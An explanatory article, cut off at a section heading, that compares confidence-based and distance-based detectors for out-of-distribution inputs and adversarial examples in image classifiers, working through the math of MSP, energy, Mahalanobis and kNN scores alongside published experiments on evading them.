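# Are distance-based detectors harder to evade than confidence scores?

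## What do confidence and distance detectors measure, and what counts as evading them?

A detector computes a score for each input to a classifier and rejects the input when the score crosses a threshold. Classifiers need detectors because they assign a label to every input. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object will give one of those ten labels to a chest X-ray, random noise, or a photograph altered to fool it. Researchers call an input of a kind absent from the training data an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, and one altered to cause a mistake an adversarial example.

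Detectors differ mainly in where they get the score. Some use the classifier's confidence in its own answer, while others measure how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from those of known data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed such a distance for detecting both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples. Later writers have credited it with some resistance to attack, but they mean different things by resistance. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, criticize the field for being ambiguous about whether the attacker is targeting the classifier or the detector.

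### Features, logits and probabilities

A neural network passes an input $x$ through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that comes out of the layer just before the last is the feature vector, or embedding; call it $z$. In the ResNet-18 image network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used for their smaller experiments, it has 512 entries. The last layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes one number per class, the logit:

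$$a_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves each probability unchanged.

Most papers define scores that are high for normal inputs, but some do the opposite. In the formulas below, a high score always means a suspicious input, so some formulas have the opposite sign from the originals.

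### Scores computed from the outputs

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the winning class. As a measure of suspicion it becomes

$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the confidence score as a baseline for others to beat. They warned against taking the score at face value, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score can still be used for detection, which requires only that unfamiliar inputs generally get lower confidence than familiar ones.

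The energy score keeps something that softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_c e^{a_c/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature that one can set to 1. The sum is dominated by its largest term, so $-E$ is roughly the largest logit. Add 5 to every logit and the energy drops by 5, although the MSP does not move. With $T=1$ the two scores obey an exact relation:

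$$\log \max_c p_c = E(x) + \max_c a_c$$

Normal inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, and these partly cancel in the MSP. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, too close for any sensible threshold to separate, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Both scores remain in use. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of OOD detection for plant diseases, uses both on the same trained network.

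### Scores computed from the features

A distance score needs reference data, normally the training set. For the Mahalanobis distance one runs all $N$ training inputs through the network, averages the features of each class $k$ to get a class mean $\mu_k$, and pools the spread of the classes around their own means into one shared covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} (z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

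A new input with features $z$ then gets a distance to each class, and its score is the smallest of them:

$$M_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k), \qquad s_{\mathrm{M}}(x) = \min_k M_k(z)$$

Strictly, this is the squared distance, but the literature omits "squared". The classes share one covariance matrix because there is rarely enough data to estimate one for each. With 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 separate entries, while the CIFAR-100 image dataset has 500 training images for each of its 100 classes.

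Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction in feature space by how much the training data vary along it. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) writes the distance as a sum over the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the independent directions of variation. A deviation $l_d$ along a direction with variance $\lambda_d$ adds $l_d^2/\lambda_d$ to the distance. For example, a deviation of 2 adds 1 where the variance is 4, and 400 where the variance is 0.01. Small deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary can therefore make up most of the distance.

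The formula assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that such clouds would produce exactly the softmax probabilities of an ordinary classifier. That doesn't prove the assumption, because other arrangements of features can produce softmax probabilities too. When Sun and colleagues ran a standard statistical test on the embeddings, they rejected normality for every class. The method still works reasonably well. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) still count Mahalanobis scores among the most effective at the scale of ImageNet, the large photograph collection used as the field's harder benchmark, but they found that performance varied a good deal between models. They traced this to differences in the length of the feature vectors, and dividing each vector by its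 length helped across 44 models.

Two "Mahalanobis detectors" may be rather different targets for an attacker. The full detector of Lee and colleagues changes each input slightly before scoring it, then takes a weighted sum of distances from several layers. A small auxiliary model learns the weights from validation examples. Other papers use only the last feature layer.

Ren and colleagues changed the score itself. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts $M_0$, the distance to a single Gaussian that one fits to all the training data without regard to class:

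$$s_{\mathrm{RM}}(x) = \min_k \left[ M_k(z) - M_0(z) \right]$$

They proposed the subtraction to fix a failure they had noticed when CIFAR-100 was the normal data and CIFAR-10 the foreign data. The foreign images stood out in the 120 directions of largest variance. In the remaining directions they looked like normal images, but those directions contributed so much to the sum that they obscured the difference. In those remaining directions, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian nearly coincide, so subtraction removes most of the contribution. One can also read the result as a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the best single class explains these features than the data set as a whole does.

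The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun and colleagues divide every feature vector by its length, store the normalised training vectors, and take the Euclidean distance from the new vector $\hat z$ to the $k$-th closest stored one, $\hat z_{(k)}$:

$$s_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 images. Because all the vectors are scaled to length one, the score depends only on the angles between them, and changing the length of the original feature vectors doesn't affect it. Some other nearest-neighbour detectors use the neighbours' labels instead of their distances.

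### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

A score becomes a detector once it has a threshold, which is usually set using only legitimate inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold for the kNN score by computing the score of each of $n$ reference inputs, sorting the scores in ascending order, and taking the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 reference inputs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 9,500th score. The detector will then reject about 5% of legitimate inputs, which is its false-positive rate.

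Much of the OOD literature uses "false-positive rate" in the opposite sense, because it treats normal data as the "positive" class. Its common metric, FPR95, is the share of *bad* inputs that get through when the threshold lets 95% of normal ones pass. An FPR95 of 100% means that the detector caught no bad inputs while flagging 5% of normal ones, which is a false-positive rate of 5% in the sense used here.

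The other common metric, AUROC, needs no threshold. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of bad inputs caught against the share of good inputs rejected as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the more useful reading. AUROC is the probability that a random bad input gets a more suspicious score than a random good one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\left( s(x_{\mathrm{bad}}) > s(x_{\mathrm{good}}) \right)$$

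A perfect detector reaches 100% and coin-tossing gives 50%.

A detector that does no better than chance therefore has an AUROC of 50%. To fall well below that, it has to rate attacked inputs as *more* normal than clean ones. This happens easily because nothing keeps an attack that lowers the suspicion score, on purpose or as a side effect, from lowering it past the level of a typical clean image. Lorenz and colleagues report AUROCs under 1% for several detectors. Reversing such a detector's scores would not fix it. Unaltered OOD inputs would still lie on the original side of the threshold, so the reversed detector would miss them, and an attacker who knew of the reversal could stop the attack halfway.

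AUROC can also make a detector look harder to evade than it is. Suppose 90% of bad inputs score higher than every good input, and the other 10% score lower than every good input. The AUROC is 90%, but an attacker who can choose which inputs to submit can evade the detector by using only that 10%.

### How large is a perturbation, and how do attackers find one?

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a change to the input that an attacker chooses to make a model or a detector err. Without a limit on its size, the attacker could trivially succeed by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the usual ways of measuring size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_0$ counts the altered pixels. Digital images commonly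 store each value in 256 steps, so limits tend to be multiples of 1/255. Lorenz and colleagues allow 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. There is no fixed conversion between the norms. Changing all 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3) of a CIFAR image by 1/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 0.22, while the same change to a 384 × 384 image gives about 2.6.

Changes this small can still do damage because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Shift every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its weight favours, and the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 1/255, the output moves by about 1.2, though no pixel value has changed by more than one step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM)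 applies the idea to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$ with respect to the input and takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(x, y) \right)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, and after each step it moves the image back inside the permitted region if it has left. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

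Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it. *DeepFool* (2015) treats the classifier as linear near the input, so the shortest route to another label is a straight line to the nearest class boundary. It moves there and repeats the calculation. The result can land exactly on the boundary, so the method scales the final perturbation up slightly by a constant factor to push it across, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the squared $L_2$ size of the perturbation and a term that favours the wrong label. The setting $\kappa$ controls how decisively the wrong label should win.

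That setting matters a good deal for detectors. When an image stops just over a boundary, the classifier gives two labels similar probabilities, which an MSP score can detect. PGD uses its whole budget to raise the loss, so its images often end up deep inside the wrong class, where the classifier's confidence is high. A detector's results against one attack may therefore be a poor guide to its results against the other.

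### What the attacker wants and knows

Three different successes go by the name of evasion. Write $\tau$ for the threshold.

- The attacker starts from a normal input and wants the classifier to mislabel it while the detector lets it through. The perturbed input must have a wrong label and also satisfy $s(x+\delta) \le \tau$.
- The attacker starts from an OOD input and wants it to pass as normal. Any label will do, so $s(x+\delta) \le \tau$ is the only condition.
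- The attacker starts from a normal input and wants the detector to reject it, so $s(x+\delta) > \tau$.

For a distance score, these goals require moving the input through feature space in different ways. To get an input mislabelled, an attacker has to move it away from its own class and close to the reference data of another. To get an OOD input accepted, the attacker has to move it close to whichever class is nearest, and to raise a false alarm, the attacker only has to move an input away from every class. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, carried out the last two attacks against the same detector, making a picture of a crab register as OOD and a picture of an aeroplane as in-distribution. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls getting a bad input accepted an integrity violation. Raising false alarms on other people's inputs is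 closer to what it calls an availability breakdown, an attack that denies them the service. A detector that is robust to one of these attacks is not necessarily robust to the others.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An oblivious attack targets the classifier without accounting for the detector, and Carlini and Wagner call the attacker in this case a zero-knowledge adversary. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries to defeat both. An adaptive attacker may have perfect knowledge, including the detector's parameters, or limited knowledge, such as the type of detector and how it was trained. With limited knowledge, the attacker can build a substitute detector and attack that, and the same attack often works on the original.

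NIST instead sorts attacks into white-box, grey-box and black-box, according to whether the attacker has full, partial or minimal knowledge of the system. These labels can be misleading in this field. Lorenz and colleagues run attacks that are white-box because the attacker sees every weight of the classifier, but also oblivious because they make no use of the detector. Oblivious attacks are the easiest test for a detector to pass.

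Attackers usually make an attack adaptive by adding the detector's score to the quantity the attack minimises, so that each step makes the input less likely to be flagged as well as working to change its label. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors this way in 2017, and found that the most obvious formula for this quantity often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

### The question in exact terms

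Suppose each score gets its own threshold $\tau_s$, set so that every detector has the same false-positive rate, say 5%. For an input $x$ and a chosen goal, let

$$\rho_s(x) = \min \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ achieves the goal against score } s$$

Distance scores are harder to evade than confidence scores if $\rho_s(x)$ is typically larger when $s$ is a distance score than when it is a confidence score, for the same classifier, inputs and norm.

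Detectors need to be compared at equal false-positive rates, because any detector can catch more attacks by rejecting more inputs. One that Carlini and Wagner tested on CIFAR-10 caught 70% of oblivious attacks but also rejected 40% of legitimate images. When the attacker's goal is mislabelling, a natural baseline is the perturbation needed to fool the classifier with no detector present. A detector can only increase that perturbation, and the size of the increase measures its benefit to the defender. Carlini and Wagner attacked a defence that retrains the classifier to recognise adversarial examples as an extra class. The average $L_2$ perturbation rose from 2.05 to 2.26, but the attack still succeeded every time, and they called the defence ineffective.

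Many experiments instead fix the size of the perturbation and report the remaining detection rate or AUROC. This is a fair substitute if the comparison accounts for how well each score performs on clean data, because a score that starts with a much higher AUROC can lose more than its rival and still finish ahead.

Nobody can compute $\rho_s(x)$ exactly for a large network. An attack finds some perturbation that works, but a better attack might find a smaller one, so every measured value is an upper bound. If evading a distance score took a larger perturbation than evading a confidence score in an experiment, the distance score may be harder to evade, or the attack on it may have been worse.

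## Why might a distance be harder to evade than a confidence score?

The usual argument is that a classifier's outputs depend on which side of its boundaries an input falls, and an input can be far from every boundary without resembling anything in the training data. Lee and colleagues gave this as their reason for measuring distances between features instead of using the outputs, which they called "label-overfitted". A distance score accepts only inputs whose features lie near known data. Someone who starts from a strange input therefore has to move its features close to that data, while a confidence score may accept the input unchanged.

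Much of this holds up as a statement about features. But attackers change pixels, and most of the trouble comes from that difference.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of these networks approaches 100% along almost any straight line out from the origin.

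To follow the proof, take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it later. There are finitely many of them, so beyond some point the line stays in a single region, where the logits are

$$a_c(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_c^\top x + d_c$$

for some fixed $v_c$ and $d_c$. The class with the largest $v_c^\top x$ eventually wins, and its lead over each other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes share the same $v_c$ within a region, which a trained network would hardly ever violate.

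In that last region the features are also linear in $\alpha$, say $z = \alpha u + t$. The gaps between logits can grow only if $u$ is nonzero, and then the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean grows like $\alpha^2$. So wherever confidence approaches certainty under the theorem, the Mahalanobis distance also goes to infinity.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a limited range. They tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until a network gave it 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

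They also attacked the confidence score directly, starting from noise images and changing each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence rose from 82.5% to 100%, and the AUROC of the confidence score fell from 82.7% to 3.5%. The 0.3 limit is nearly ten times the common 8/255.

Training can fix much of this. When Hein and colleagues trained the network to give low confidence to the highest-confidence noise image they could find near each noise sample, the AUROC on attacked noise rose to 99.9%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also proved that a different type of network, whose logits are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points, gives every class nearly equal probability far from the data. A confidence score can therefore behave like a distance score if the network computes its outputs from distances, which ordinary classifiers don't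 do.

### The term that softmax cancels

Lee and colleagues derived their score from Gaussian discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian cloud of features and assigns an input to the cloud that most probably produced it. Let $\beta_c$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $c$, and let the clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Then

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\beta_c\, e^{-M_c(z)/2}}{\sum_j \beta_j\, e^{-M_j(z)/2}}$$

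where $M_c$ is the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$. Multiplying it out gives

$$M_c(z) = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it contributes the same factor to the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels. What remains is a softmax over logits that are linear in the features:

$$a_c = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \beta_c$$

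If the classes are equally common, one can drop $\log\beta_c$ and write the distance score as

$$s_{\mathrm{M}}(x) = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - 2\max_c a_c$$

The MSP and the energy score both lack the distance's quadratic term because they are functions of the linear logits. An attacker can therefore raise one class's logit without limit by moving features in the direction that favours that class. The same movement lowers the distance score at first, then raises it as the quadratic term overtakes the linear one.

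The relative Mahalanobis distance cancels most of the quadratic term a second time. The covariance of all the data, $\Sigma_0$, equals $\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. One can choose coordinates $u_j$, with the overall mean at zero, in which $\Sigma$ is the identity and the covariance of the class means is diagonal with entries $b_j$. If $m_{kj}$ is the position of class $k$ along coordinate $j$, then

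$$M_k - M_0 = \sum_j \left[ (u_j - m_{kj})^2 - \frac{u_j^2}{1+b_j} \right]$$

Along a direction where the class means coincide, $m_{kj}$ and $b_j$ are both zero, so the bracket is zero. Ten class means can differ along at most nine independent directions, so with 512 features at least 503 directions contribute nothing. In the other directions, a fraction $b_j/(1+b_j)$ of the quadratic term remains.

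Ren and colleagues simulated foreign data that differed from the normal classes only along the direction that separated those classes. The relative distance reached an AUROC of 100%, while the ordinary distance reached 83.13% because the other directions added noise to the sum. The relative distance is weak when an input is abnormal only in directions that don't separate the classes.

### Two classes in a plane

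A small example shows how much the quadratic term helps a defender. Suppose two equally common classes have two-dimensional features, with means $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and each class has the identity matrix as its covariance.

Set the distance threshold at a squared distance of 5.99, which takes in 95% of each cloud. The detector then accepts two overlapping discs of radius 2.45. The confidence depends on the first coordinate alone:

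$$\max_c p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4|z_1|}}$$

With a threshold of 0.85, the confidence detector rejects a strip of half-width 0.43 around the boundary and accepts the rest of the plane. The two detectors reject about 4% and 5% of legitimate inputs, so the comparison is nearly fair. For the relative distance, the second coordinate cancels, leaving a score of $0.8z_1^2 - 4|z_1| + 4$. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector using this score accepts every point with $|z_1|$ between 0.39 and 4.61.

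The table gives the shortest move, in feature space, that evades each detector.

| Start and goal | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier at (2, 6), get accepted | 0 | 3.55 | 0 |
| Outlier at (20, 0), get accepted | 0 | 15.55 | 15.39 |
| Normal input at (−2, 0), get mislabelled and accepted | 2.43 | 2.00 | 2.39 |

The outlier at $(2,6)$ has a confidence of 99.97% and passes the confidence test without moving. It is 6 away from the nearest class mean, so it has to move 3.55 to enter a disc.

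In the last row, the confidence detector is harder to evade. A point that starts at $(-2,0)$ and moves just past the boundary has travelled 2. Its squared distance to the wrong class mean is then 4, so the distance detector accepts it. Its confidence is barely above 50%, so the confidence detector rejects it until it has travelled another 0.43. Each detector therefore accepts some points that the other rejects, and which is harder to evade depends on what the attacker wants.

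### Hundreds of dimensions

The two-dimensional example exaggerates how much a distance threshold catches. Suppose there are 512 features, all independent Gaussians with variance 1. The squared distance of a legitimate input from its class mean then averages 512, and the threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate inputs is about 566. An input that is ordinary in 511 directions and 6 away from the mean in the last one averages $511 + 36 = 547$, so it would usually pass. The two-dimensional detector easily rejected the corresponding outlier at $(2,6)$.

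The slack also helps an attacker who wants a wrong label. In this model, a typical input shifted to the midpoint between two class means would still fall under the threshold even if the means were almost 15 standard deviations apart.

A distance detects foreign inputs because they are slightly off in many directions at once. If every deviation is 10% larger than normal, the squared distance averages about 620, well over the threshold. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found this pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-10. Photographs of house numbers and adversarial examples made with FGSM both varied more than normal images did, even along directions where the training features hardly varied.

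These turned out to be directions the classifier barely uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi sorted the 512 directions by how much the training features varied along them. A classifier built on the top nine was 94.1% accurate, as good as one built on all 512, while one built on the remaining 503 was only 20.5% accurate. But the remaining directions were better for detecting house numbers. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 94.05% on them, compared with 88.09% on the top nine and 93.92% on all 512. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that people had misunderstood why the method works, since its strength came from information of little use for classification.

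This is a better argument for distances than the one about far-off outliers. An attack that targets only the label doesn't control those 503 directions, so it is likely to leave a trace in them. An adaptive attacker has to control them all at once, and how hard this is depends on the network. The relative distance loses much of this advantage because it subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted without class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested that distance by itself, and on the house numbers it matched the class-based distance at 93.92%.

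If the two kinds of score use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN, a softmax score with a temperature and a small adjustment to the input, to their single-Gaussian detector. On a CIFAR-100 network, the combination raised the AUROC from 74.1% to 86.3% for out-of-distribution images from a dataset they hadn't used for tuning. But it was more fragile against unfamiliar adversarial attacks, which they had expected because such attacks manipulate confidence directly.

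### Wang's sensitivity argument

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives another reason to prefer distances, though it studies classifiers rather than detectors. An ordinary classifier's last layer scores each class by the inner product of the features with a weight vector. A distance-based layer instead uses the Euclidean distance from the features to a class centre. Wang trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 without any special defence. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed at very small perturbations, while the distance network's accuracy stayed high.

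Wang explains this by relative sensitivity, the fraction by which a score changes when the features move by $e$:

$$S_{\text{inner}} = \frac{|e^\top w|}{|z^\top w|} = \frac{\lVert e\rVert\,|\cos\gamma|}{\lVert z\rVert\,|\cos\theta|}, \qquad S_{\text{dist}} = \frac{\big|\,\lVert z+e-m\rVert - \lVert z-m\rVert\,\big|}{\lVert z-m\rVert} \le \frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\lVert z-m\rVert}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the angle between the movement and the weight vector, and $\theta$ the angle between the features and the weight vector. The bound on the right is the triangle inequality: moving a point by $\lVert e\rVert$ can't change its distance to anything by more than that. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the features and the class centre, then $\lVert z-m\rVert$ is at least $\lVert z\rVert \sin\varphi$. The inner product is therefore at least as sensitive as the distance whenever

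$$\frac{|\cos\theta|}{|\sin\varphi|} \le |\cos\gamma|$$

If features were random vectors in a high-dimensional space, they would be nearly perpendicular to the weight vectors and centres, so the left side would be close to zero and the condition would almost always hold. Real features aren't random, and Wang measured their angles in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. In the ordinary network, features made an average angle of 67° with the weight vector of their own class and 90° with those of other classes. In the distance network, the average angles to the centres were 74° and 101°. For an input's own class, these averages put the left side at about 0.41, so the condition holds when the movement is within about 66° of the line along the weight vector. For other classes, it holds for almost any direction of movement.

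The derivation assumes that features and their movements have the same length in both networks, although the networks learn different features. It also leaves out the offsets $b_c$ and treats the two angles as independent.

Does lower relative sensitivity mean that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the decision? Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers only individual logits and that the effect on the overall prediction "remains an open question". In general the answer is no. A label depends on the differences between scores, and adding 5 to every logit changes every relative sensitivity without changing any label. In fact a nearest-centre classifier *is* a linear layer, because

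$$\lVert z-m_c\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2m_c^\top z + \lVert m_c\rVert^2$$

and the first term cancels when one compares classes, just as it did in the discriminant analysis. An ordinary layer with weights $m_c$ and offsets $-\tfrac12\lVert m_c\rVert^2$ gives exactly the same labels.

In the plane with two classes, moving the point $(1,3)$ left by 0.5 halves its inner product with $(2,0)$, from 2 to 1, but increases its distance to $(2,0)$ by only 6%, from 3.16 to 3.35. By Wang's measure, the inner product is about eight times as sensitive, yet both rules change the label at the same place, after a move of 1. If Wang's distance network really is more robust, the cause must be the features and centres that it learned. Otherwise, it may only appear more robust because the attack worked less well on it. Neither explanation would show that a *detector* gains from using distance, since a detector's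 threshold depends on the quadratic term and a label doesn't.

The larger experiments gave mixed results. Wang replaced the last layers of networks that others had already trained to resist attack. A plain distance rule improved one CIFAR-100 model's accuracy by 4.6 points under one attack, but it lowered the strongest ImageNet model's accuracy under attack from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang's proposed hybrid blends long-run class centres with centres computed from the current batch of inputs, using the labels that the ordinary layer predicts for them, and picks the nearest blended centre. With a little adversarial fine-tuning, this raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 to 2.7 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 models lost 1.1 to 2.5 points on clean images. Some of the gain may come from the fine-tuning, because Wang compared these models with the original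 ones, which got no extra fine-tuning.

Wang also warns that the hybrid is hard to attack because its gradients are misleading, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. As an input changes, the predicted labels jump from one class to another, which moves the centres abruptly and points gradient attacks in the wrong direction. An early version that used only the batch centres seemed robust purely for this reason, and attacking the ordinary layer instead broke the defence. Wang therefore attacked two smoother stand-ins for the hybrid, added a random-search attack that needs no gradients, and reported the worst result. Those figures are still upper bounds on robustness, because attacks on a better stand-in might find more failures.

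### From features to pixels

So far every move has been a move in feature space. An attacker has to produce it by changing pixels, and a feature distance gives good directions for doing so. The Mahalanobis distance is a differentiable function of the input, and Lee and colleagues rely on this in their own detector. Before scoring an input, they change it to

$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x M_{\hat c}(x) \right)$$

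where $\hat c$ is the nearest class. This is FGSM with the distance in place of the classifier's loss. They do it because the step separates normal from foreign inputs: on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 93.92% to 98.30%. An attacker can simply take the same step many times.

The squared distance also has a strong gradient where the attacker needs one. At the outlier $(2,6)$ its slope is 12, and it falls fastest straight towards the class mean. The softmax confidence there is so close to 1 that its slope is about 0.001.

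How far a pixel change moves the features depends on the encoder, the part of the network that computes them. Suppose a pixel change of length 1 can move the features by 10 along the second axis of the plane but only by 1 along the first. The outlier's move of 3.55 then requires a pixel change of only 0.36, so the distance score loses nine-tenths of its advantage even though the score itself is unchanged.

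Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, stress that an unconstrained encoder can turn an arbitrarily small change to the input into an arbitrarily large change in the features. They trained encoders on three image collections, froze them, and compared three ways of assigning labels from the same features: a linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear rule chosen to leave a wide margin between classes), and a rule that picks the nearest prototype, with one prototype per class. On MNIST, when the PGD attack changed each pixel by up to 0.20, the accuracy of all three essentially collapsed. The prototype rule kept 52.9% accuracy when they also trained the encoder with a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how far it stretches small changes. The experiment tested how inputs were labelled, not whether they were rejected, but it held the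 features fixed, and switching to a distance gave no protection with an ordinary encoder.

Some distance scores also lose the bounded region that started the argument. The kNN score of Sun and colleagues divides each feature vector by its length, and for two vectors of length one,

$$\lVert \hat z - \hat r\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The Euclidean distance is then just a function of cosine similarity. Wang notes that a distance classifier built this way has the same form as an ordinary layer. As a detector, it accepts a cone of features that extends to infinity. The point $(20,0)$ lies in exactly the same direction as a class mean, so the normalised distance between them is zero, though the Mahalanobis detector rejects it by a wide margin. The score does keep some of the advantage over softmax. The outlier $(2,6)$ points 72° away from the nearest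 class mean, and a detector could reject it for that.

### Blind spots and mimicry

*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways to evade a detector. In blind-spot evasion, the attack ends up far from all the training data, in a region that the detector happens to accept. In mimicry, the attack takes on the feature values of legitimate data. The outlier at $(2,6)$ exploits a blind spot of the confidence score, and it becomes mimicry once the attacker moves it into a disc.

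They split the harm done by an attack accordingly. Let $e_0$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on unaltered data, and $e_1$ the lowest on attacked data. Let $r$ be the error rate, on attacked data, of the classifier that does best on unaltered data. The attack raises that classifier's error rate by $r - e_0$. This increase is the sum of the feature vulnerability, $e_1 - e_0$, and the learning vulnerability, $r - e_1$.

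Blind spots are a learning vulnerability. A better rule, such as a distance threshold, can remove them by enclosing the legitimate data and rejecting everything outside it. A feature vulnerability arises when an attack makes bad inputs look like legitimate ones in the features the detector uses, and no rule based on those features can remove it.

Maiorca and colleagues' malware detector counted elements of a Flash file, such as images and calls to system functions, and the attacker could only add elements. After 100 additions, the attack evaded every detector based on a support vector machine. Retraining on the attacks helped little. The researchers estimated an upper bound on the unavoidable error, which comes from overlap between malicious and benign files. With 100 additions, the attack raised this bound by 0.076 against the original detector and by 0.131 against the retrained one. Retraining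 had driven the attacks further into the benign region, where the detector couldn't reject them without also rejecting benign files.

An attack on an image network can produce features that mimic those of another class even when the attacker ignores the detector. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied networks trained so long that the features of each class had shrunk almost to a single point and the network predicted the class with the nearest mean. They attacked CIFAR-10 training images with PGD at 8/255. The features jumped from one class mean to near another, pointing in nearly the same direction as the new mean but varying in length. A score that uses only angles therefore has little left to detect, while one that also depends on length may still reject the image.

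When Su and colleagues assigned each attacked image to the nearest class mean in an early layer, they recovered the true label about 40% of the time, so many of these images had not yet moved to the wrong class. Disagreement between layers may be a sign of attack, but a detector that adds up distances from several layers can miss it. Lee and colleagues' detector finds the nearest class separately in each layer, so an image that is close to the dogs in an early layer and close to the cats in the last one gets a small distance in both.

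## How do the two compare when the attacker ignores the detector?

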